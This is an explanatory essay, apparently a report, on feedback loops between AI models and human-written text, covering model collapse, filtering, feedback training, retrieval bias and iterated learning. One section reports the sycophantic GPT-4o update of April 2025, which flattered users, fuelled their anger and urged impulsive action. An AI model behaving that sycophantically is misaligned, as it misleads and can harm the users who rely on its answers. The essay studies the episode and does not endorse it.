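In Riis's model, a group of programs learn from a shared body of text and publish new text into it. Each program chooses its next word partly by looking a few words ahead to check whether the continuation would still work, so it can use longer patterns than an ordinary *n*-gram model, which looks only at the previous *n* − 1 words. Under what Riis calls descriptive publication, the programs publish whatever they generate, so the new text reflects their current patterns. The shared text then becomes shallow, meaning that the *n*-gram model could have produced all of it and looking ahead no longer helps. Normative publication, which rewards quality, correctness or novelty,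 can preserve deeper structure.

For example, a model that sees only the previous two words can't tell whether a bracket opened ten words earlier still needs closing. If its text goes straight into the shared record, brackets there open and close haphazardly, so a later model with a longer memory has no rule to learn. The rule stays in the record if a publisher rejects text with unclosed brackets.

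Riis measures the depth of a text by how far its longer word sequences differ from what the short-context model would produce. If the programs look *L* words ahead and the vocabulary has *s* words, this difference is at most *L* × log<sub>2</sub>*s* bits. In a calculation with a five-word vocabulary and two words of lookahead, the maximum is 4.64 bits. Over 40 rounds, the difference fell almost to zero under descriptive publication but settled above zero under normative publication.

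A normative rule works only if it requires patterns that the short-context model can't produce. A rule that rewards pleasant, confident wording might not require them. The proof also covers only gradual rules, which give near misses some weight, and not strict pass-or-fail filters. Text with deep structure can also be false, since an elaborate false theory can have plenty of it.

Filtering for good results also has a drawback. Published proofs and working computer code usually leave out earlier failed attempts. Riis points out that omitting these attempts helps a model learn to imitate finished work but may make it harder for the model to learn how to search for a solution or fix a mistake.

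### How far the proofs apply to chatbots

Riis's theorems are about *n*-gram models, which count word sequences, and he does not claim that the neural networks behind chatbots follow the same equations. A simple *n*-gram model gives zero probability to a word it has never seen, whereas a neural network usually gives every word some probability and can combine familiar words into sentences that are not in its training data.

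Riis argues more generally that training a model to predict the next word pulls it towards the word patterns in public text, as far as the model can represent them. If newly published text changes those patterns, later models will tend to learn the changed version. This gives the direction of the effect but not how quickly a large neural network would lose rare content.

In Le's experiments, the drift equations predicted the share of rare words in every round to within 3 percentage points for the trigram models. They were much less accurate for OPT-125m trained only on its own output, predicting that 33% of the rare words would remain after ten rounds, when 59% did. This was probably because Le restarted each round from Meta's original model, which had already learned rare words from human text. To test this, Le ran sequences on recent research abstracts with 30% fresh text. The models' ability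 to predict rare words levelled off when each round restarted from the original model, but kept getting worse when each round continued from the previous one.

### Checking for errors and choosing what people like

A filter that detects errors can turn a harmful loop into a useful one. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained small neural networks on arithmetic, where the right answers are known. A network trained on another network's unchecked answers did worse than the network that wrote them, even with 10 million examples, 50 times as many as the first network had learned from. The researchers then used verifiers of varying quality to select the training answers. Random selection scored 0.5 for quality, and a perfect verifier scored 1. A fairly weak verifier, scoring about 0.6, was enough for the new network to do better than the one that wrote its training data.

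*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that an outside verifier can prevent collapse and bring early improvements, but that the model eventually settles at the verifier's "knowledge center". Any error the verifier can't detect can therefore remain. If the verifiers are people who learned the same error from an earlier model, their approval is no longer independent evidence that the text is correct.

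Guo and colleagues tested filtering on two larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, over ten rounds. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. Without a filter, the score rose to 0.47 in the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the best 70% of the text prevented the fall, but keeping a random 70% did not. Another model chose the best passages by testing whether they answered questions, were consistent and kept their meaning when summarised, so a clear and consistent falsehood could pass every test.

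Other filters make collapse worse. Le had OPT-125m produce twice as much text as it needed and kept the half that the model rated most probable. After ten rounds, only 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. Filtering this way removes unusual content, and the text it keeps is not necessarily accurate.

Selecting the texts people like can narrow text in the same way. Le cites a proof by Ferbach and others that repeated selection by any fixed score concentrates a model on the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose half the texts on a question take side A and half take side B, and in each round curators keep 52 of every 100 A texts and 48 of every 100 B texts. If each new model reproduces the mixture it was trained on, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 52/48 each round. After 50 rounds of this same mild preference, 98% of the texts take side A.

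Selecting synthetic data by reward score may also stop helping after a while. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that models trained on the same amount of selected data each round improved at first and then got worse. Increasing the amount each round usually gave steadier progress.

A filter can also counteract whatever a model overproduces. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) used an AI-text detector to choose training data. Le suggests this works because the detector penalises features that are too common in model output. The detector would not by itself favour true statements over false ones.

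### Do minority views behave like rare words?

Shumailov and colleagues warn that losing rare content could make models less fair, because improbable events often matter to marginalised groups. A view that few people hold can be rare in text, but many minority views are common enough to survive drift. Suppose 20% of 10,000 statements on a question support a minority view, and each round draws 10,000 new statements at random in the current proportions. After 50 rounds, that share would typically have moved by only about 3 percentage points. A view with a single statement among the 10,000 would have a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, the same as the rare word.

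Selection is much more dangerous for the larger minority. If curators keep 48 of every 100 statements of the minority view and 52 of every 100 other statements, the view's share falls from 20% to less than 0.5% over the same 50 rounds. A model that always gives the most likely answer could remove the view in one round, similar to how Glickman and Sharot's network turned a slight bias in people's judgements of faces into a strong one.

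Unlike a word, a view can also be expressed in many ways, so a model that has lost one sentence may still reproduce the view from others. But the best arguments for it may depend on rare facts and long chains of reasoning, and Riis's experiments suggest that longer patterns disappear faster than single words. Retrained models might therefore still state a minority view but no longer give the reasons that once made it persuasive, though none of these experiments measured that.

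The closest test of beliefs is Le's experiment with 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities. Le trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived, using 30% fresh text and 70% text from the previous model. In some sequences, people moved between rounds, and the fresh text always gave their current city. The table shows average results for rounds 6 to 10.

| How each round began | Chance that a person moved | Correct city | Outdated city |
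|---|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| From the original model | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| From the previous model | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| From the previous model | 40% | 28% | 21% |

Models trained only on fresh text gave the correct city for about 53% to 55% of people and an outdated one for at most 3%. Copying therefore left models missing some facts and also made them repeat old answers that had become false. Continuing training from the previous model preserved more true facts and more outdated ones.

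These facts were simpler than most beliefs because each had one right answer. The fresh text was also always correct, whereas in the full loop some of the people writing it will have got their answers from a model.

### Training on text that AI has edited

*The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) classes AI-assisted writing as "semi-synthetic" data and predicts that it will blur the distinction between real and synthetic text. None of the experiments above trained a model on text that people wrote and AI then revised. The detector study comes fairly close, since its training examples combine a human-written opening with a model's continuation. Le cites work by Zhu and others that mixes human and synthetic text word by word or in smaller pieces. There, selecting synthetic text for its similarity to human text had little effect, whereas the same kind of filter removed nearly all the rare words in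 Le's trigram experiments. This suggests that results from fully generated text may not apply to mixed text.

Edited text may do less damage, because a report that a chatbot has polished can still add its author's own measurements to the training data as independent evidence. The greater danger is that the edits push text in one direction, as Abdulhai and colleagues found in AI revisions of student essays.

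A simple calculation compares retraining on generated text with retraining on edited text. Suppose a model's lean equals the average lean of its training text, human writers have no lean, and the text a model generates leans by *b* more than its training text did. If half of each round's training text is generated and half is human, a lean of *x* becomes 0.5 × (*x* + *b*) in the next round. The loop gain is 0.5, and the lean settles at *b*. If the generated half is replaced by human text that the model has edited to move it a fifth of the way towards its own position, the next lean is 0.5 × 0.2 × (*x* + *b*). The loop gain is then 0.1, and the lean settles at about 0.11*b*.

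The second figure holds only if writers keep their original views. If they adopt some of the model's lean, the text they write without AI will shift too, and the gain will be higher. Edited text is also harder to filter out, because discarding it would lose the facts and arguments that people contributed.

Researchers could test this by training one model on a large set of human texts and another on AI-edited versions of the same texts. Comparing their answers would show which facts disappeared and whether the second model's opinions had shifted. Repeating the process with newly written human texts each round would show whether the shift keeps growing or levels off.

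## User feedback and live web search as faster routes back

What people write takes months or years to affect a model's answers through pretraining, because a developer has to collect new web pages, train a model on them and release it. User feedback and live web search are faster. Developers adjust existing models using people's ratings, comparisons and conversations. Many assistants also search the web while they answer, so a new page can affect answers as soon as the search tool finds it.

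### How a rating changes a model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a pretrained model on examples of ideal answers. The model then answers prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

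To turn people's choices into scores, the usual method assumes that every answer has a fixed value. If answers A and B have values *a* and *b*, a person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>)

If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the best estimate of *a* − *b* is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

This formula does not account for how the raters formed their preference. Suppose the developer trains the model to give more answers like A, people read such answers for a few months, and 65 of 100 raters now prefer A. The estimate rises to ln(65/35), or about 0.62. The developer would take this as stronger evidence of what people want, although five of the 100 prefer A only because of the model. Logged choices in autocomplete have a similar flaw, but the search engine can address it by shuffling the list. To address it here, the developer would need raters who had not been using the model.

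Ratings can also remove errors. Someone who checks an answer, finds it wrong and gives it a thumbs-down supplies independent evidence. The effect of feedback therefore depends on how many raters check answers and how many reward what they like to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

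The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The episode is good evidence that an update can change a model's behaviour for all its users within days. It is weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause, because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and did not report results from removing one change at a time.

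Before the release, OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it could not catch a fault that users enjoyed. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the favourable user results.

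OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a user's rating probably takes weeks or months to affect the model. Once an update is released, it reaches users quickly.

### When each model learns from its own audience

If users of different models hold different political views, their feedback could make the models diverge. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) call this the centrifugal alignment spiral in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. It can happen only if people's politics affect which model they choose, each audience's feedback changes its model in lasting ways, and people notice the differences and choose accordingly.

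There is direct evidence that politics affects which AI system people choose. In an experiment by the same group, 1,884 Americans judged output from four AI systems and later chose one to use, with a reward for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 in the later, rewarded one. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports stronger but uneven sorting between two chatbots designed to lean left or right. In that study, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

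Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated users' feedback about 500 political survey questions. The users were 90% Democrats for one copy in each pair and 90% Republicans for the other. Each user compared the model's candidate answers, preferring the one most popular in their party and rejecting the least popular. On 160 new questions where the parties differ widely, the two copies chose different answers 40.9% of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all five runs of each model, the differences on average matched the politics of the feedback.

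These figures come from a deliberate stress test. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Some of the disagreement is also probably due to chance, and the researchers did not train pairs on identical feedback to measure how much. A separate experiment on a smaller Qwen model gives a rough estimate. Its two copies still differed on 3.8% of questions when both received feedback from the same mixed population, compared with 31.9% when each learned only from its own audience.

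Nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences between such copies and choose between them. The researchers instead simulated 5,000 users with fixed opinions and four models that start almost alike. In every round, users tend to choose the model closest to their views. Each model then moves a fraction η of the way towards the average opinion of its users, while a correction of strength λ pulls it back towards neutral.

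While the models are still close together, these rules can be reduced to a single loop gain. The gap between two models is multiplied each round by about

1 + η(0.41α − 1) − λ

where α is how strongly users respond to political fit and 0.41 is users' average distance from the centre, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the main settings of η = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and α = 4, the gain is about 1.02 and the gap grows. With α = 2, it is about 0.98 and the gap shrinks. The human experiment is compatible with values of α from about 1 to 4, depending on how different people think the models are, which the experiment did not measure. It therefore can't settle whether the models would diverge, and Törnberg and colleagues do not claim that they must.

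Model collapse and AI editing in social networks lead to convergence because everyone draws on the same text or the same AI. Here each model has its own audience and so its own feedback loop. When the researchers shuffled the feedback between models, or gave every model the same pooled feedback, the divergence largely disappeared. Opinions could also become more alike among the users of each model while becoming less alike between models.

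The simulated users never learn from the models, which leaves out half of the feedback loop. Adding that half could have opposing effects. Because of the pull towards neutral, each model settles nearer the centre than its average user, so users who adopted some of its views would on average become more moderate. But they would also fit their chosen model better and have less reason to leave it.

A single model can also divide its users by giving them different answers. When Törnberg and colleagues trained models on feedback labelled with the user's party, telling the model that the user was a Democrat or a Republican changed 19% to 24% of Mistral's answers but only 3% to 4% of Qwen's. Commercial assistants already adapt in this way, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Grok accommodated conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers, while Claude refused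 to give most users an opinion but engaged more with conservatives, without agreeing with them more. These patterns changed between versions.

### AI-written pages in search answers

An assistant with live search turns the user's question into queries, retrieves pages and writes an answer based on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Its largest use is probably Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, which more than 2 billion people see, according to company figures cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found them on 51.5% of the queries it describes as most typical of real users. Their reach depends on company decisions that can change quickly. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2025, AI Overviews spread from 7 to 229 countries and the share of Covid queries with an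 AI answer rose from 1% to over 66%.

Some of the pages these answers cite are AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, the detector classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. These are probably underestimates, because the detector missed about 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

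Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a much higher share of AI-written sources for ChatGPT, 38.9% in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. They used a different detector and counted partly AI-written pages as AI-generated. The share also depends heavily on what people ask. Most of their questions asked for the best product, business or place of some kind, which marketers write about heavily. On more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, the June share was 27.5%.

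AI-written pages are not necessarily worse, and findings on the quality of AI search's sources are mixed. *The Rise of AI Search* found more low-credibility sources in AI search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the websites AI Overviews cite are more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, although 29.8% of the cited websites do not appear on that page.

### Do retrieval systems favour AI-written text?

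A neural retriever ranks pages by converting the query and each page into lists of numbers and comparing them. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that paired human-written passages with AI-written versions that had the same meaning. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples of relevant and irrelevant passages ranked the AI versions higher almost throughout. The other eight gave mixed results.

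Training seems to create the preference for AI-written text. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) compared the retriever Contriever before and after training on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries and relevant passages. Before this training, its top results on a collection of scientific abstracts scored 27.7 for finding the right human-written text and 22.7 for finding the AI version. Afterward, the scores were 24.0 and 31.0. Huang and colleagues saw the same shift in all three retrievers they trained this way.

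The reason for this bias is less certain. Huang and colleagues point out that passages marked as relevant, like AI-written passages, tend to be more fluent and use more specific words, so a retriever can learn to reward style. But perplexity, a measure of fluency, correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores (between −0.02 and −0.03), and Xion and Nejdl found in a separate test that it matched relevance little better than chance. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias both by choosing training examples with more similar styles and by removing the style-related part of the retriever's numbers.

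Going back to older keyword search may not be safer. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) planted harmful pages in a collection and found that a keyword method let through about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers based on language models let through less.

Bias can also enter after retrieval. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones with the same search rank, mainly because of citations from outside the retrieved results. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a model's existing knowledge affects what it searches for and which of the retrieved pages it cites. A page that repeats what the model would have answered anyway may therefore be more likely to be cited.

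### When an answer becomes its own source

Druck and Smith simulated what happens when someone publishes an assistant's answer and the assistant later retrieves it. Their most realistic version worked like this:

1. Collect the web pages that an assistant had cited for a question.
2. Retrieve the ten most relevant passages and have a model answer the question ten times.
3. Have the model expand one answer into an online article without changing its content.
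4. Add the article to the collection and repeat, for up to 30 rounds.

The researchers counted a question about the best products or places as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same ones. In the largest test, with 742 such questions, 7% had collapsed at the start and 74% at the end. Across all versions of the simulation, 79.6% of 1,528 runs ended in collapse. Answers did not collapse when the researchers added no articles.

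In another version, each round replaced one original page with an article based on the model's answer. The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-written pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. At those rates, one of the model's own articles among ten sources would receive about a third of all citations. Quality explained only part of this advantage. Among sources that a model had given top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were still 38.2% for its own articles and 13.3% for the original pages.

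Chance then strongly influences which answer wins. Nine runs of a question about the best Twitch streamers each ended with a different set of names. Random drift determines which answer gets published early, and the model's tendency to favor its own articles helps that answer persist.

The simulation probably exaggerates the speed of collapse, because it included no new human-written pages and its articles added nothing to the answers. Druck and Smith, who work at a marketing firm, do not claim that such a collapse is already happening. They note that filtering out AI-written pages would miss an article that a person wrote in their own words from a chatbot's list.

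### Comparing the three routes

| | Pretraining on public text | Training on user feedback | Live search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months or years | Weeks or months to train, days to release | As soon as the search tool finds a page |
| What outsiders can see | Rarely the training text or which parts of it shaped an answer | The change in behaviour, but not the ratings | The cited pages, but often not whether AI wrote them |
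| How to undo an error | Retrain on better text | Restore an earlier version | Remove the page or rank it lower |
| Who can correct it | The developer and, slowly, anyone who publishes | The developer, if users or testers notice | The search company, the page's publisher and readers who check sources |

Live search gives outsiders the most opportunity to correct an error, or to plant one, since anyone can read a cited page and publish a competing one. With user feedback, the developer has nearly all the control, so OpenAI could easily reverse the GPT-4o update, but users depended on the company to recognise the problem.

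Reversing a change to an AI system does not reverse its effects on people. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but this did not undo any advice users had accepted or text they had published in the meantime. Likewise, removing a false page from search leaves in place any articles people based on AI answers that cited it. Those articles can turn up in later searches, and a developer may eventually collect them for pretraining.

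## What long chains of learners converge on

When someone bases an article on an AI answer and a developer then trains a model on that article, each learner learns from what an earlier one produced. Cognitive scientists call this iterated learning. Each learner sees examples from the previous one, infers the rule behind them and produces new examples for the next. Kirby introduced the model in 2001 to study how languages change as they pass between generations, but it applies equally to beliefs. The learners can be people, models or both.

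### How a chain forgets where it started

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed such chains for learners who use Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for combining expectations with evidence. A learner's prior is the probability she gives each rule before she sees any examples. She updates these probabilities after seeing some examples, then picks a rule at random according to the new probabilities. Far enough down the chain, the chance that a learner holds a particular rule equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw.

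Suppose there are two rules, A and B, and everyone's prior gives A a probability of 60%. Each learner sees one example. Half of all examples fit both rules equally well, and the rest point to the previous learner's rule 95% of the time. (Griffiths and Kalish use the same settings in one of their illustrations.) A learner who sees an ambiguous example picks A with a probability of 60%. An example that points to A raises this to 97%, and one that points to B lowers it to 7%. Someone who learns from a believer in B therefore picks A with a probability of

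0.5 × 0.60 + 0.475 × 0.07 + 0.025 × 0.97 ≈ 0.36

The same calculation gives 0.76 for someone who learns from a believer in A. Repeating it down the chain gives the chance that each later learner picks A.

| Steps from the start | Chain started by a believer in A | Chain started by a believer in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 2 | 66% | 50% |
| 3 | 63% | 56% |
| 5 | 60% | 59% |

Each step multiplies the gap between the two chains by about 0.4, as if each learner copied the previous one's rule 40% of the time and otherwise fell back on the prior. With clearer examples, the gap shrinks more slowly, but the chains still converge on the same result. If only one example in ten is ambiguous, the factor is 0.72, and a gap of about 4 points remains after ten steps.

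The chain settles at the prior because only that mixture of beliefs stays the same after another round of learning. Suppose the prior probability of A is 60% and 60% of learners hold A. The next learner then sees examples as often as she expects, so she too will conclude A 60% of the time on average. The first evidence loses its influence because it enters the chain only once, whereas every learner applies the prior.

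The result of this calculation does not depend on whether A or B is true. If B is true, a chain started by someone who knows it ends with 60% of learners wrong. If A is true, a chain started by someone who is mistaken ends with 60% of learners right, up from 36% after the first step. The loop moves learners toward their shared prior, so it removes errors that conflict with the prior but restores those the prior contains. The sampling loss that removes rare words from retrained models has no such preferred direction.

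The proof assumes that all learners share one prior, that each learns from a single predecessor, and that they know how reliable the examples are. It also assumes that the chain can move between rules. This would fail if examples were never ambiguous or wrong, because every learner would then keep the first learner's rule.

Chains of people behave roughly as the theorem predicts. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn from the previous person's answers how one quantity depends on another, and the chains converged on the relationships people find natural. In a 1961 experiment, confederates gave implausible estimates at the start of a chain, and their influence soon disappeared as new people took over.

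### Choosing the best answer, or checking the world

The outcome changes if learners always pick the most probable rule. In the example, they now choose A in every ambiguous case, because A has the higher prior. A believer in B passes on A 52.5% of the time, while a believer in A passes on B only 2.5% of the time. The chain settles with about 95% of learners holding A. The result is the same for any prior for A between just over 50% and just under 95%, so a tiny preference can have the same effect as a strong one. If only one example in ten is ambiguous, 76% of learners end up holding A. The network in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment exaggerated people's bias in a similar way.

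Fresh evidence makes the chain more accurate. Suppose B is true and each learner also sees one example directly from the world, as ambiguous and as reliable as the others. The share who wrongly pick A then settles at 34% instead of 60%. With five fresh examples each, it settles at 5%. A person who saw only five fresh examples and had no predecessor would be wrong 6% of the time, so learning from a predecessor now reduces error slightly. The first learner's influence still fades, but the long-run result now depends on the fresh evidence as well as the prior.

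### Language models as learners in a chain

Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Ren and others that applies the theorem to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. Ren and others proved that if in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, a model that repeatedly learns from its own output moves steadily towards its prior biases. A model's prior here includes everything that makes one answer easier for it to reach than another, such as its pretraining and preference training.

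Researchers have also used such chains as a measuring tool. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) runs a model on its own answers until they settle, and treats the result as the model's prior. The paper warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Researchers who ignore the difference may mistake model collapse for convergence to a prior.

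It also matters whether a model samples an answer or picks the most likely one. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a method for telling which a model does. A chatbot may do both at different stages. Griffiths and Kalish note that the usual way of training neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. The finished model may then draw its words at random.

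When Guo and colleagues retrained models on 50,000 passages of model-written text each round, grammatical consistency rose and then fell, which a steady movement towards a fixed prior does not explain. Like human learners, the models also made irregular patterns more regular, and how much they did so depended on how common the patterns were. The theorem therefore seems a better guide to the direction of early changes than to the whole course of retraining.

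### Whose expectations win in a mixed chain

People and models have different priors, so the theorem can't say directly where a mixed chain ends. The copying version of the worked example can be extended to cover it. Suppose models make up a share *m* of the learners, in random order. Models ignore their predecessor and fall back on their own expectations a fraction *f*<sub>M</sub> of the time, and people do so a fraction *f*<sub>P</sub> of the time. If those expectations favour A with probabilities *a*<sub>M</sub> and *a*<sub>P</sub>, the long-run share holding A is

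(*m* *f*<sub>M</sub> *a*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − *m*) *f*<sub>P</sub> *a*<sub>P</sub>) / (*m* *f*<sub>M</sub> + (1 − *m*) *f*<sub>P</sub>)

The table uses invented values, with models favouring A 90% of the time and people 30%.

| Share of models | Models fall back | People fall back | Long-run share holding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 78% |
| 50% | 20% | 80% | 42% |
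| 10% | 80% | 20% | 48% |

Learners that keep less of what they receive have more influence on the outcome. In the last row, models are a tenth of the learners but have nearly a third of the weight. A model that appears only once loses its influence as people pass its answer on, however good the answer was.

The formula treats both sets of expectations as fixed. In the full feedback loop, uptake can change people's expectations and retraining can change the model's. If people's expectations moved from 30% to 50% in favour of A, the value in the first row would rise from 60% to 70%.

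### When people lose an algorithm's better solution

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an algorithm appears once in a chain of people. Their 177 participants looked for the highest-scoring eight-move route through small networks, where each move won or lost points. People tend to avoid routes that begin with a large loss, even when bigger gains follow. The researchers chose 400 networks where this caution hurts and 400 where it helps.

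The researchers ran two chains of eight players for each network, 1,600 chains in all. Each player watched the previous player's route, saw its score and then had 15 seconds to enter their own. In one of the two chains, the second player was an algorithm. The researchers had tuned it to score about as well as people in general but to accept early losses. They did not tell players whether the route they watched came from a person or an algorithm.

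On the networks where caution hurts, the next person scored about 31 points more than the corresponding person in an all-human chain (95% confidence interval 15 to 46), eight times what all-human chains gained per generation. The person after that scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and players from the fifth onwards showed no sign of a benefit.

People copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's routes than from human routes with the same score. They also copied less from human routes that contained large losses, so they were reacting to the content of the routes and not to their source. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that any single contribution would eventually disappear from a chain of this kind, but people's dislike of losses made this happen faster. In their simulations, including algorithms throughout the chain kept performance above that of all-human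 chains on these networks.

### When people keep it

A later experiment reached the opposite result. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, gave 1,155 people a similar task in which the best strategy was again to accept early losses. They set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the first eight players were machines that had learned the strategy from 1,000 practice networks. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from.

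In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used the strategy in every generation. In the other six, it spread at first and then disappeared. By the last generation, people in mixed populations still scored about 229 points more than those in all-human ones (95% confidence interval 72 to 407), although the machines had been gone since the start. Between 30% and 50% of the people in mixed populations could also describe the strategy in writing, so they had not merely copied moves.

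In the first experiment, players saw only one predecessor's score, so they had nothing to compare it with. In the second, they could pick the most successful player, and 90% of the first generation to learn from others chose a machine. The scores came from the task itself, so they gave learners independent evidence at every step. In the researchers' simulation, the machines' contribution did not last when learners picked a teacher at random. *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* supports the same explanation without any AI. Over 12 generations, in 20 populations totaling 3,450 people, choosing whom to learn from preserved rare discoveries about how to sort numbers.

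The second Brinkmann experiment also used machines that were much better than people, and their strategy worked on every network, whereas the solution passed on in the first experiment was for only one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), which announced the second study's publication in *Nature Communications*, gives three conditions for a machine's discovery to last. People must be unlikely to find it alone, able to learn it and able to see that it works better. Many opinions, such as views on the death penalty, fail the last condition because there is no score to compare them by.

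Professional Go players departed from standard openings more often after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) found that the disruption was modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded games. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones. Other research cited in the 2022 Brinkmann study found that professionals' moves increasingly matched those of a strong program after 2017. These findings can both be true, since players can choose better moves without varying their openings more. Professionals also train with such programs daily, so they see the program's moves repeatedly rather than passing on what they learned from a single early encounter.

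### Mixed networks and diversity

Creative work has no single best answer, so researchers can ask whether a chain narrows the range of ideas. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged writers in a five-by-five grid for 25 rounds. Each writer chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. Every network started from the same short story about a man named John, whose cat had been playing with his missing key. One network had only people, one had only GPT-4o and one had both. The study included 879 human writers in total.

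The researchers measured diversity by how little the stories' wording overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI-only network started as the most diverse, but its diversity fell by 0.034 as its stories converged on dreams and outer space. The mixed network started about as diverse as the human-only network, but its diversity rose by 0.098 and it finished as the most diverse of the three. People kept John, the cat and the keys, while GPT-4o discarded much of what it received and added new material. In the mixed network, people's stories fell between the two styles.

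More diversity did not mean higher ratings. On a five-point scale, other people rated the AI-only stories 3.57 for creativity on average, compared with 2.48 for the all-human stories and 2.33 for the mixed ones. Judging by the number of participants, there appears to have been only one network of each kind, so chance events early in a network could explain some of the differences. A network that contains two styles of writing will also have less overlap in wording, even if neither style becomes more varied.

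Other experiments make it more plausible that mixing helps. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of people and AI did better at a word-guessing task than groups of only people or only AI. Combining different AI systems produced only part of the benefit. Youngblood and colleagues report a similar partial benefit from putting GPT and Claude in the same story network. They also describe search experiments in which models on their own settled into a single strategy in 99% of rounds, while people explored more widely.

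These results are compatible with studies finding that AI-supplied ideas make different people's writing more alike. As Youngblood and colleagues point out, those studies mostly pooled work that people had produced separately using the same model. In a chain or network, people can also preserve and develop what others have written, which gives their own habits more chances to counteract the model's influence. But none of these network experiments retrained the AI on the stories it had helped to produce, so they test the links between AI output, people and text, but not the effect of retraining on that text.

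People's habits can also narrow a chain that includes both humans and AI. A study of 130,882 lines of remixes on Artbreeder, a website where users remix one another's AI-generated images, found that the lines drifted towards a few recurring themes. Users preferred to build on simpler, less novel images, even though the more novel ones led to more popular remixes. The image generator also contributed, because it made some kinds of picture easier to produce than others.

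## How circular evidence can fix a false belief in place

When each learner in a chain hears only from the one before, an early mistake fades as it passes along. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that a loop between many people and one AI can instead preserve an early mistake permanently. They call this lock-in, when a belief is so dominant and so confidently held that new evidence no longer shifts it.

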